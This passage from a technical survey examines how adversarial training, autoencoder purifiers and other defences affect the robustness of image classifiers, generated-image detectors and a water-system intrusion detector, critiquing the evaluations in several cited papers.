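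Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives no additional security against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Their data don't support this, and there is some evidence against it. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that training on Gaussian noise, combined with a bounded activation function, raised the average distance by about 20% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on MNIST. They say adversarial training raises it significantly more but give no figure.

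#### The better result on MNIST

On MNIST, where the L-infinity budget was 0.3, AdvAE appears to resist both kinds of attack.

| Attack | No defence | HGD | AdvAE | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| FGSM | 41.1% | 57.1% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| PGD | 1.6% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.7% | 93.0% |

The PGD result is impressive, and clean accuracy falls by only half a point. The 82.7% under Carlini-Wagner is harder to interpret, because without a distance limit a successful perturbation exists for practically every image. Unless the test had an unstated limit, 82.7% is the share of images on which the optimiser failed to find one.

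The attack may have given too little weight to changing the label. Attacking a more robust system requires a larger constant $c$, and Li and colleagues don't say which values they tried. The purifier may also have learned to round pixels towards black or white, which would leave the optimiser with little gradient. Either way, the figure doesn't establish robustness at any particular L2 distance. The CIFAR-10 result, which looks worse, is closer to what a working attack without a limit should produce.

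Setting a budget for the L2 attack avoids this problem, because the accuracy then measures robustness at a stated distance. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests a purifier and classifier together using 200 PGD steps, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 in one test and an L2 budget of 1 in another. It averages the gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier.

### Using AdvAE with other classifiers

Li and colleagues also placed their MNIST purifier in front of classifiers it had not been trained with and ran white-box attacks on each new combination. Accuracy under PGD was 94.8% with the original classifier and between 88.2% and 90.9% with three other convolutional networks. With a fully connected network, accuracy was 71.8% under PGD and only 79.7% on clean images.

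The low clean accuracy suggests that the purifier had adapted its output to the original classifier. On MNIST, its training loss had no reconstruction term, so nothing directly required the output to resemble the input digit. Training the purifier with three convolutional classifiers at once raised the fully connected network's accuracy to 95.0% on clean images and 85.4% under PGD. This kind of transfer was not tested on CIFAR-10.

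### Autoencoders without adversarial training

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, trained an autoencoder only to reconstruct images, placed it in front of a classifier, and attacked the two together. The table shows their MNIST results.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| FGSM, 20/255 | 69.9% | 89.0% |
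| FGSM, 80/255 | 2.2% | 50.2% |
| PGD, 20/255 | 30.6% | 71.2% |
| PGD, 80/255 | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5% | 9.4% |

Even without adversarial training, the autoencoder gives considerable protection against small perturbations on MNIST. At 80/255, accuracy is 50.2% under FGSM but only 2.5% under PGD, so most of the apparent gain against FGSM at this size disappears when the attacker takes more steps. On CIFAR-10, the benefit is small even at 5/255, where the autoencoder raises accuracy under PGD from 2.6% to 5.1%.

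Kim and colleagues give no distances for Carlini-Wagner, so the change from 8.5% to 9.4% is almost no evidence about robustness. The four Carlini-Wagner accuracies they report for MNIST and CIFAR-10 all lie between 8.5% and 10.8%, possibly because the attack drew its target class at random from all ten classes. The target would then be the correct class about one time in ten, and those images would stay correctly classified.

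Kim and colleagues argue that gradient masking doesn't explain the autoencoder's benefit, because the autoencoder also helped against perturbations computed on other networks. But it sometimes helped much less against those perturbations. In the white-box FGSM test at 20/255, the autoencoder raised accuracy from about 70% to 89%. In a black-box FGSM test where the classifier alone also scored about 70%, it raised accuracy only to 73%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that smaller gradients may have contributed to the white-box result on MNIST.

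Placing the autoencoder in front of classifiers trained with PGD improved accuracy under attack on MNIST but reduced it on CIFAR-10. Adding an ordinary autoencoder to an already robust classifier may therefore fail to make it safer.

#### Carlini-Wagner with a limit on each pixel

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder Reconstructions against Carlini-Wagner Adversarial Attacks*, Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò (2020) ran Carlini-Wagner attacks on the autoencoder and classifier together, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of Belgian traffic signs. After each step, they clipped the perturbation so that no pixel changed by more than the budget $\varepsilon$, and they plotted accuracy against $\varepsilon$.

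Autoencoders trained with stronger Gaussian noise made the system more robust. Training them to remove the noise rather than reproduce it helped considerably in some cases and did no apparent harm in the others. A contractive penalty, which discourages the latent code from changing sharply with the input, gave mixed results.

The attack may still have been too weak. It ran for only 100 iterations, and its loss favoured perturbations with a small L2 norm, even though any perturbation within the pixel limit was allowed. An attack that used the full pixel limit might have lowered the curves.

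Hlihor and colleagues also increased the random noise that a VAE adds to its latent code. This improved accuracy under large perturbations but reduced it on clean images. They computed the attack with the noise switched off, to avoid noisy gradients. An attacker could instead average the gradient over many samples, as Tramèr and colleagues did with another VAE defence, and find perturbations that work despite the noise. The measured benefit may therefore be too high.

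#### MagNet and APE-GAN

MagNet, published in 2017, uses autoencoders in two ways. Detectors reject images that look abnormal, and a reformer replaces each remaining image with its reconstruction. The defender trains several reformers and picks one at random. The MagNet paper claims robustness only in a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the classifier's weights and that MagNet is in use, but not the weights of MagNet's autoencoders.

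Carlini and Wagner showed that hiding these weights gives little protection. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and minimised

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell_j(x+\delta) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x+\delta) - \tau_j,\, 0\big).$$

The loss $\ell_j$ is low when the classifier assigns the attacker's target class to the image from reformer $j$. The last term penalises images whose score $D_j$ exceeds the threshold $\tau_j$ of detector $j$. The attackers made their own detectors stricter than the defender's and required the classifier to be slightly more confident in its mistake, so that the images would also fool autoencoders they had never seen.

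The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. With MagNet, the average L2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST (37%) and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 (50%). The attacker therefore had to make larger changes, but this gain is far smaller than the original claim suggested, and a better search by the attacker might reduce it.

They also attacked APE-GAN, a purifier trained on FGSM images. It had no detectors, and they attacked the purifier and classifier together as a white box. The attack succeeded on every image. The average distance from the original image was 6% larger than for the undefended classifier on MNIST and 67% larger on CIFAR-10.

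Purifying the attacked images with APE-GAN made them worse. It increased their average distance from the originals by about a third, from 4.3 to 5.8, and made faint lines in them more visible.

### Good reconstruction without robust classification

A purifier can reconstruct attacked images accurately and still fail to protect the classifier. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that such cases exist in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*

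Their proof uses an autoencoder that copies its input. Its error on clean images is zero, and its squared error on an attacked image is at most $\varepsilon^2$, which is small when the attack budget $\varepsilon$ is small. They choose clean images at least $2\varepsilon$ apart and a classifier that is almost certain of the right label at each clean image but gives that label almost no probability anywhere else within $\varepsilon$ of the image. The copied perturbation changes the pixels very little but still makes the classifier fail.

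The proof uses an artificial classifier, but the problem also arises in practice. If an attack changes every pixel value by 8/255, an autoencoder that copies its input has a PSNR of about 30 dB against the clean image. This error is smaller than that of Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder on clean photographs, yet copying the input leaves the classifier unprotected.

The proposition doesn't show that minimising reconstruction error under attack is the wrong goal, because the copier's error is small but not the smallest possible. The clean images in the proof are well separated, so a better autoencoder could replace each attacked image with the nearest clean one. Its reconstruction error under attack would be zero, so the classifier would be almost certain of the right label.

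#### The contrastive remedy

Liu and colleagues propose Contrastive Robust Preprocessing Defense (CRoPD), which trains the autoencoder to minimise

$$\lVert D(E(x)) - x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell_{\text{con}}\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big).$$

The contrastive loss $\ell_{\text{con}}$ is low when the perturbed image's code points in nearly the same direction as the clean image's code and codes of different images point in different directions. This training needs neither labels nor the classifier. The developer then puts the autoencoder in front of a large pretrained vision model and trains a final linear layer on that model's output.

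They support the method with a theorem that bounds how much an attack can raise the classification loss:

$$\text{loss under attack} - \text{clean loss} \;\le\; M\sqrt{2 - 2\tau\big(\ln(N+1) - L_{\text{con}}\big)}.$$

$L_{\text{con}}$ is the average contrastive loss, $N$ is the number of codes used for comparison, and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in direction. The constant $M$ limits how fast the classification loss can change with the code. The output of the classifier in their proposition changes abruptly next to every clean image, so the classifier has no such limit and the theorem doesn't cover it.

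The bound can also be loose. In the form used in the proof, the contrastive loss can't fall below zero, so with $\tau = 0.1$ and 62 comparison codes, for example, the square root is at least 1.08. It represents the distance between two codes of length 1, which can't exceed 2 anyway, so even a perfect contrastive loss would guarantee little.

The experiments support the method more strongly than the theorem does. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with gradients computed through the whole system.

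| Purifier | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56% | 2.83% | 1.19% | 5.08% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 90.93% | 10.04% | 4.95% | 6.93% |
| ARAE | 87.96% | 18.38% | 7.73% | 13.44% |
| CRoPD | 79.31% | 47.99% | 40.31% | 66.05% |

CRoPD does far better than ARAE, Salehi and colleagues' method, which Liu and colleagues present as training on reconstruction error under attack. But ARAE's attack maximises the shift in the latent code, so the comparison is an imperfect test of Liu and colleagues' proposition. CRoPD's advantage also depends on the data. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, CRoPD scored 54.80% under twenty-step PGD and ARAE scored 53.69%, a difference within the margin of error, and CRoPD's clean accuracy was more than nine points lower than ARAE's.

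The AutoAttack result is suspicious because CRoPD scores almost 26 points higher against it than against twenty-step PGD, and an ensemble such as AutoAttack should normally do at least as much damage. *AMRM-Pure* says that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based purifiers because it relies on their misleading gradients. CRoPD is not a diffusion model, but it was trained with FGSM, and one-step training can cause gradient masking. Doubling the number of PGD steps also lowered its accuracy from 47.99% to 40.31%, so a longer attack might lower it further. Liu and colleagues did not test Carlini-Wagner.

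On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, CRoPD reached at most 87.03% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, and that required adversarial training of the final layer as well. Adversarial training of the whole vision model reached 95.39%. CRoPD's main advantage is that it trains faster. On CIFAR-100, training the purifier and the final layer took about 8 hours, compared with 19.6 hours for adversarial training of the vision model.

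## Detectors that rely on reconstruction error

Some detectors measure how closely an autoencoder or diffusion model reconstructs an image to decide whether the image is real or generated. Others flag abnormal sensor readings in the same way. An attacker only has to push the reconstruction error across a threshold to fool either kind.

### Three detectors for generated images

The autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion or a similar generator can reconstruct the generator's own images closely, because its decoder has already produced them once. Reconstructing a photograph usually introduces small errors in its fine detail. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) uses this difference to detect generated images without any training. It measures the LPIPS distance between an image and its reconstruction, and classifies the image as generated if the distance is below a threshold. When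 there are several autoencoders, it uses the smallest distance. On images from seven generators, the average precision was 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

*DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. DIRE runs these steps backwards to turn an image into noise, then forwards to rebuild it. A classifier takes as its input the absolute difference between the original and the reconstruction at each pixel.

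*LaRE²* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to an image's latent code, has a diffusion model predict that noise in a single step, and records the squared prediction error as a map. The classifier uses this map to weight features that a pretrained network extracts from the image itself, so LaRE² can also pick up cues unrelated to reconstruction error.

### The size of the signal

The difference in reconstruction error between generated images and photographs is small, so detection depends on how the error is measured. When Ricker and colleagues replaced LPIPS with the mean squared pixel error, average precision on images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 fell from 0.959 to 0.534. Image content also affects detection, because autoencoders reconstruct plain areas accurately even in photographs.

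DIRE's signal may be weaker than its first results suggested. Ricker and colleagues found that the published difference images were saved as JPEG for real photographs and as lossless PNG for generated images. When they saved both as JPEG, the accuracy of the published classifiers fell from over 99% to about 50%, because the classifiers had learned to recognise compression.

A linear example shows how the gap in reconstruction error between real and generated images limits a detector's robustness. Suppose generated images lie in a subspace, real images lie at a distance of 1 from it, and the autoencoder is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace. The reconstruction error is then 0 for generated images and 1 for real ones, and the best threshold is 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, perpendicular to the subspace, can move either kind of image to the threshold. No threshold can protect both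 kinds of image against perturbations longer than half the gap between their errors.

$P$ removes this perturbation completely, but the reconstruction error still includes all of it. An autoencoder that copied perturbations would avoid this problem, but it would also copy the fine detail of photographs, so the detector would have nothing to detect.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in *Fragile Reconstruction* when they tried to clean attacked images by adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model. In the examples they give, this lowered accuracy even on unattacked images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. The cleaning makes photographs look more like the diffusion model's own output, which removes the difference the detectors rely on.

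### Adversarial training of DIRE and LaRE²

Jiang and colleagues trained a separate version of each detector for each of four generators, ADM (which works on pixels), Stable Diffusion 1.5, VQDM (which uses discrete latent codes) and the newer FLUX. Each training set had 40,000 photographs and 40,000 generated images. Before any defence was applied, a 100-step white-box PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to nearly zero for every detector and generator.

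They then retrained DIRE and LaRE² against PGD with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 and with 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. They kept whichever of the 16 combinations gave the highest robust accuracy on validation images. The table shows the results, with robust accuracy again measured using the 100-step attack at 8/255.

| Detector | Generator | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% |
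| DIRE | FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| DIRE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% |
| DIRE | VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% |
| LaRE² | ADM | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| LaRE² | FLUX | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| LaRE² | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| LaRE² | VQDM | 75.5% | 38.5% |

Adversarial training failed for DIRE on every generator. LaRE² did very well on FLUX and gained some robustness on the other three generators. However, half of the test images are real, so a detector that labeled every image as generated would score 50% under any attack, and LaRE² beats that score only on FLUX.

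### The signal-to-noise explanation

Jiang and colleagues explain the difference between the detectors by how much an attack changes the reconstruction features $\phi(x)$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\lVert\phi(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2}.$$

For DIRE, $\rho$ averages about 0.9, so the attack's change to the difference image is nearly as large as the difference image itself. LaRE² has lower values, and its robust accuracy is highest where $\rho$ is low. Adversarial training lowered $\rho$. The researchers conclude that the defence can work only if the signal can still be distinguished from the adversarial noise.

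This is plausible, and the linear example also suggests it. But the experiment doesn't establish it, because the two detectors were not trained against the same kind of attack.

An attack on the pixels has to run through DIRE's whole diffusion process. Luo and colleagues found that DIRE takes more than two seconds per image on a V100 graphics card. At that speed, one pass through 80,000 images with eight attack steps each would take about 15 days, not counting the gradients. Jiang and colleagues therefore computed the difference images in advance and perturbed those directly, with a limit of 0.0089 instead of the 8/255 pixel budget, but their test attack perturbed the pixels.

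The paper doesn't show that the training perturbations were large enough to cover the changes the test attack makes to the difference image. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and both use the same scale, they were large enough only if the difference image's typical value is below about 0.01, or 2.5/255. The paper doesn't report this value.

The scores of 0.0% also suggest a mismatch. If the training attack had removed the signal, the classifier could have reduced its loss by assigning every image a probability of 50%, and we would expect both accuracies to be near 50%. A classifier that scores 85.6% on clean images and 0.0% under attack still relies on the signal, so it probably never trained on the perturbations that fool it.

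For LaRE², Jiang and colleagues perturbed the pixels and recomputed the error map, but left the map out of the gradient to save computation. LaRE²'s classifier also takes the image as input, so its 90.3% on FLUX may depend little on reconstruction error. A fairer test would attack both detectors through their complete pipelines during training and include a version of LaRE² that receives only the error map.

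$\rho$ also doesn't measure how much of the useful signal survives. Suppose the features are $(10, 1)$ for real images and $(10, -1)$ for generated ones. An attack that changes the first number by 9 gives a $\rho$ of 0.9 but leaves the classes easy to separate. Changing the second number by 2 gives a $\rho$ of only 0.2 but turns one class into the other.

#### Detectors that use other cues

Adversarial training can also fail for detectors that don't use reconstruction error. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several versions of adversarial training on six such detectors. Training didn't converge, and accuracy stayed around 50% or lower with and without an attack. The same training did not fail this way for a network that distinguishes dogs from cats.

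Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to "feature entanglement". They estimated that, for clean images, the network's features carried almost no information about the correct label throughout training. This mostly restates the failure, since features that don't predict the label carry no information about it. A simpler explanation is that real and generated images differ in finer details than dogs and cats do, so a small perturbation can hide the difference. That would support a general version of the small-signal account, with reconstruction error as one example.

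The optimisation may also be part of the problem. Raj and colleagues had to begin with clean images to keep their reconstruction network from diverging, and doing the same might help here. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) report that using a feature extractor pretrained for robustness made detectors significantly more robust to their strongest attack. They present this as preliminary, but it suggests that a detector's starting point matters.

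### Detectors with no classifier to train

AEROBLADE compares a fixed distance with a threshold, so there is no classifier to retrain. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer) tests it along with two successors, HFI and RDD. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy, which reduces the influence of plain backgrounds. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy.

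The evaluation used 300 generated and 100 real images, perturbed only the generated ones, and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a random real image has a larger reconstruction error than a random generated one. For all three detectors, the AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below, no better than guessing, at perturbation budgets of 3/255 or 4/255.

Keeping the detector secret gives little protection. Someone who generates an image with an open model already has the model's autoencoder, and perturbations made for one autoencoder also worked against others.

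A developer could still retrain the autoencoder, for example by making only the encoder robust, as Lee and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion. The earlier autoencoder $W = P + 3uv^\top$ shows what this might achieve. A perturbation of length 1 along $v$ raises the reconstruction error of a generated image from 0 to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Training that removes the $3uv^\top$ term lowers this error to 1, so the attacker would need a perturbation about three times as long to cause the same error. The remaining error is the perturbation itself, which is in the input regardless of training. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Demchenko and colleagues tested this defence.

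Demchenko and colleagues found two effects that weaken the attacks. Light JPEG compression or blurring slightly improved detection of attacked images, but stronger processing made it worse. RDD's optional score, which measures how well a diffusion model can denoise the latent code, became more useful as the perturbation grew, because the perturbed codes were less like those the diffusion model was trained on.

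In a test on 100 Midjourney images, adding the latent score clearly helped against an attack on the latent code, but much less against an attack on the reconstruction. Neither attack targeted the score, so an adaptive attack might remove the benefit. Demchenko and colleagues leave effective defences to future work.

### An autoencoder that monitors a water system

Reconstruction error can also reveal an intrusion into an industrial system. Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, studied an autoencoder that monitors 51 features of a simulated water distribution system. The autoencoder is trained only on normal operation, so it reconstructs abnormal readings poorly. To avoid detection, an intruder therefore has to lower the reconstruction error, whereas someone hiding a generated image has to raise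 it.

Flatscher and colleagues compared ordinary training with two defences. The first, adversarial training, follows Salehi and colleagues' approach, in which the autoencoder learns to reconstruct normal readings from perturbed ones while keeping their codes similar. The second, sensitivity-based training, penalises changes in the code under small random noise and takes less computation.

They then tried to disguise 407 abnormal samples with PGD. "Hardness of evasion" is the average L2 length of the smallest perturbation that succeeded, divided by the number of features the attacker could change. The table gives this figure and then the share of attacks that failed.

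| Features the attacker can change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Sensitivity-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.0123; 22.7% | 0.0215; 18.3% | 0.0087; 22.0% |
| 37 | 0.0114; 24.7% | 0.0082; 18.8% | 0.0097; 21.5% |
| 25 | 0.0069; 26.7% | 0.0107; 22.5% | 0.0104; 25.7% |
| 13 | 0.0018; 42.1% | 0.0210; 44.3% | 0.0022; 39.1% |
| 1 | Near 0; 60.9% | Near 0; 58.2% | Near 0; 61.3% |

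Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised the hardness of evasion with 51, 25 and 13 features, but it increased the number of failed attacks only with 13. Sensitivity-based training raised the hardness with 25 features or fewer. Flatscher and colleagues conclude that neither method helps in every scenario. Detection of undisguised attacks hardly changed. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.668 with ordinary training, 0.678 with adversarial training and 0.656 with sensitivity-based training.

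The two measures can disagree because the average perturbation length covers only successful attacks, so a few extra successes with long perturbations can raise it. With all 51 features, the success rate rose by 4.4 points under adversarial training. These extra successes could explain the whole increase in hardness only if their perturbations were about 15 times as long as the original average, so the defence probably had some real effect too.

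The attack's failure rates with all 51 features are weak evidence of robustness. Because the attack had no size limit, a solution always existed, and the rates only measure how often the optimiser failed to find one.

With one feature, the average perturbation is smaller than a single step of the attack, so the autoencoder would probably have missed most of the "successful" samples without any perturbation.

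The training perturbations may also have been too small. Sensitivity-based training used noise with a standard deviation of 0.000015 per feature, or a total length of about 0.0001. With all 51 features available, the average perturbation that fooled the ordinary autoencoder was about 0.63 long, roughly 6,000 times as much.

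## Other defences compared with adversarial training

Most alternatives to adversarial training come from research on VAEs. Several make an autoencoder less sensitive without running an attack during training, and one leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects the latent code before decoding. Only a few results compare any of them with adversarial training on the same data and against the same attack.

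### Encoder noise and sensitivity

Camuto and colleagues, who introduced $r$-robustness, also worked out what gives a VAE a large margin of robustness. For small perturbations, the margin is at least

$$\frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_0)}{\lVert J\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the encoder's smallest standard deviation, and $p_0$ is the probability that the encoder's noise alone leaves the reconstruction within $r$ of the noise-free one. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%. $J$ is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and $\lVert J\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

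A small perturbation shifts the mean of the code by at most $\lVert J\rVert_F$ times its own length. If this shift is small compared with the noise, the codes of the clean and attacked images largely overlap, so the decoder's output distributions for the two images can't differ much. With $\sigma_{\min} = 0.1$, $p_0 = 0.9$ and $\lVert J\rVert_F = 0.5$, the margin is at least 0.26. Doubling the noise would double this bound if $p_0$ stayed the same, but noisier codes give worse reconstructions. Once $p_0$ falls to 0.5, the bound is zero.

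Camuto and colleagues checked this by adding a constant of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the standard deviations of MNIST models. The larger the constant, the larger the measured margin, and the better the models withstood maximum damage attacks. But the formula is not a guarantee, because it ignores the encoder's curvature and assumes the attack changes only the mean of the code.

### Regularising the latent code

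Raising $\beta$ in a $\beta$-VAE increases the encoder's noise and shrinks its Jacobian, but makes reconstructions much worse. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) reports that the squared error on clean MNIST digits rose from 579 at $\beta = 1$ to 2,499 at $\beta = 10$.

Willetts and colleagues therefore penalise only part of the KL term, the total correlation

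$$D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,\textstyle\prod_j q(z_j)\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. It is zero when the coordinates of the code are independent. The resulting model, the $\beta$-TCVAE, loses less reconstruction quality than a $\beta$-VAE as $\beta$ grows.

To reduce the loss further, they moved to a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent variables. The penalty didn't help at first, probably because the decoder read only the lowest layer, so an attacker needed to control only that one. Their Seatbelt-VAE passes all $L$ layers to the decoder, penalises the total correlation of the top layer and maximises

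$$\text{ELBO} - (\beta-1)\,D_{KL}\big(q(z^L)\,\|\,\textstyle\prod_j q(z^L_j)\big),$$

where the ELBO is the usual VAE objective. Estimating the penalty takes large batches, because $q(z)$ depends on the whole dataset.

Willetts and colleagues tested the models with three targeted attacks, two that tried to match the target's latent code and one that tried to match its image. They adapted the latent attacks to the Seatbelt-VAE by matching all its layers at once, which worked better than attacking the top or bottom layer alone. On pictures of chairs and faces, the largest values of $\beta$ increased the attacker's remaining latent loss by a factor of about ten million, while the negative log-likelihood of the target image only doubled. Most of the increase in latent loss probably reflects the scale of the KL divergence, so the likelihood is the better measure of protection.

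Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latent codes. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy from 57% to 16% for an ordinary VAE, from 49% to 26% for the $\beta$-TCVAE and from 48% to 39% for the Seatbelt-VAE. But the attack penalised the size of the perturbation instead of setting a fixed limit. Such an attack leaves the image almost unchanged when the optimiser finds no useful direction, as they observed with the Seatbelt-VAE. Part of the Seatbelt-VAE's advantage may therefore come from smaller perturbations.

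The single-layer version's advantage also seems to depend on the attack being targeted. Kuzina and colleagues ran an untargeted latent attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 and measured the MS-SSIM between clean and attacked reconstructions. The $\beta$-TCVAE scored 0.45 on MNIST, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary VAE. On Fashion-MNIST it did worse than the ordinary VAE (0.42 against 0.47), although they had picked the most robust of three values of $\beta$. They didn't test the Seatbelt-VAE. Neither group compared these penalties with adversarial training, so we don't know which would do better.

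### Gradient penalties

A developer can also penalise sensitivity directly by adding to the training loss the size of a gradient with respect to the pixels. Training on this penalty requires backpropagating through a backward pass, so the technique is called double backpropagation.

It is closely related to adversarial training. For a small L2 budget $\varepsilon$, the highest loss an attacker can cause is approximately

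$$\ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x)\rVert_2,$$

so penalising the gradient's length imitates training against a one-step attack. It can also cause gradient masking in the same way, so a tester should attack the result with PGD from random starts.

Penalising the gradient of the shift loss at the clean image does nothing, because that gradient is always zero. Penalising $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ avoids this problem and doesn't require computing the full Jacobian $J$. If $v$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian values, one backward pass gives $J^\top v$, and the average of $\lVert J^\top v\rVert_2^2$ over random draws of $v$ equals $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$.

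However, this penalty doesn't distinguish between useful and harmful sensitivity. Consider again a linear autoencoder $W = sP + g\,uv^\top$, where $P$ projects onto the $k$-dimensional subspace of clean images and $g$ measures the response to changes outside it. The training loss for a clean image $x$ is

$$(1-s)^2\lVert x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,(k s^2 + g^2).$$

Its minimum has $g = 0$, which removes the fault, but it also has $s = \lVert x\rVert_2^2/(\lVert x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda k)$. For images of length 10, with $k = 20$ dimensions and $\lambda = 0.5$, $s$ is 0.91, so the autoencoder dims every clean image by 9%. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 would leave $s$ at 1. In this linear case, a much smaller $\lambda$ would also remove the fault with hardly any dimming, but a deep network uses the same weights for both kinds of sensitivity.

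Camuto and colleagues tried penalising the Jacobian of a VAE's encoder and found that it made the VAE a worse generative model, so they varied the encoder's noise instead. They give no figures for the penalty and no comparison with adversarial training.

### Certified limits on stretching

A hard limit on each layer can guarantee low sensitivity, which a penalty only encourages. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* describes how to build such limits into a VAE. Before each pass through the network, an iterative procedure adjusts every weight matrix so that it doesn't lengthen any vector. The activation function, GroupSort, sorts values within small groups and doesn't increase distances either. The network multiplies each of its $L$ layers by $M^{1/L}$ (1.71 for three layers and $M = 5$), so the whole network stretches distances by at most $M$, its Lipschitz constant.

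The certificate also covers the encoder's noise. Suppose the decoder has Lipschitz constant $a$, the encoder's mean has constant $b$, and the developer fixes the encoder's standard deviations at $\sigma$. The reconstruction is then more likely than not to stay within $r$ of the clean one for every perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2a^2} - 4\lVert\sigma\rVert_2^2}.$$

The paper also derives a second bound and uses the larger of the two. The MNIST experiments use $r = 8$ and $\lVert\sigma\rVert_2 = 0.1$. The formula gives a certified L2 distance of 0.22 if both constants are 5, and 0.05 if both are 10.

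No attack, adaptive or not, can break this guarantee, but it is weak. The certificate still allows a perturbation of length 0.22 to move the reconstruction by 8, so it rules out only amplification greater than 36-fold. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 on an MNIST digit can have an L2 length of 0.88, four times the certified distance.

The measured robustness is better than the certified robustness. Under maximum damage attacks, the constrained VAEs had larger average margins than a standard VAE at every constant tested. The useful constants were between about 5 and 10. Smaller constants degraded reconstructions too much, and larger ones left the VAEs about as robust as standard ones. The experiments used small fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

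The tests compared this method only with a standard VAE. Raj and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better than limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, but their networks reconstruct images from compressed measurements and have no robustness certificate.

### Correcting the latent code by sampling

Kuzina and colleagues leave the VAE's training alone. They assume that an attack on the encoder produces a code that explains the attacked image badly. If a slightly altered 3 receives the code of an 8, for example, the decoder outputs an 8, which doesn't match the input. The defender can then search for a better code by lowering

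$$U(z) = -\log p(x'|z) - \log p(z),$$

where $x'$ is the image received. $U$ is low when the code reconstructs that image well and is plausible under the prior.

The search uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws random samples from a distribution by taking many small steps:

1. Encode $x'$ and draw a code $z$.
2. Give the code a random momentum and move it in small steps, using the gradient of $U$.
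3. Accept the new code with a probability that depends on the change in total energy, which is $U$ plus the energy of the momentum. Otherwise keep the old code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds of times, then decode the result.

In the linear example, suppose the encoder causes the harmful response $3uv^\top$ and the decoder can output only images in the subspace. The code that best explains an attacked image $x + \delta$ then decodes to about $P(x+\delta)$. Sampling therefore gives the same result here as adversarial training, without retraining.

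The table shows results for an ordinary VAE with and without sampling. The attacker knew only the encoder and, for the accuracy figures, a linear classifier on the latent code. Coloured MNIST is MNIST with digits in seven colours, and its accuracy figures are for recognising the digit.

| Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reconstructions, budget 0.2 | 0.36 → 0.76 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.90 |
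| Squared error on clean images | 579 → 478 | 814 → 764 | 261 → 206 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 90% → 76% | 78% → 56% | 100% → 42% |
| Accuracy, budget 0.1 | 8% → 25% | 0% → 14% | 4% → 16% |

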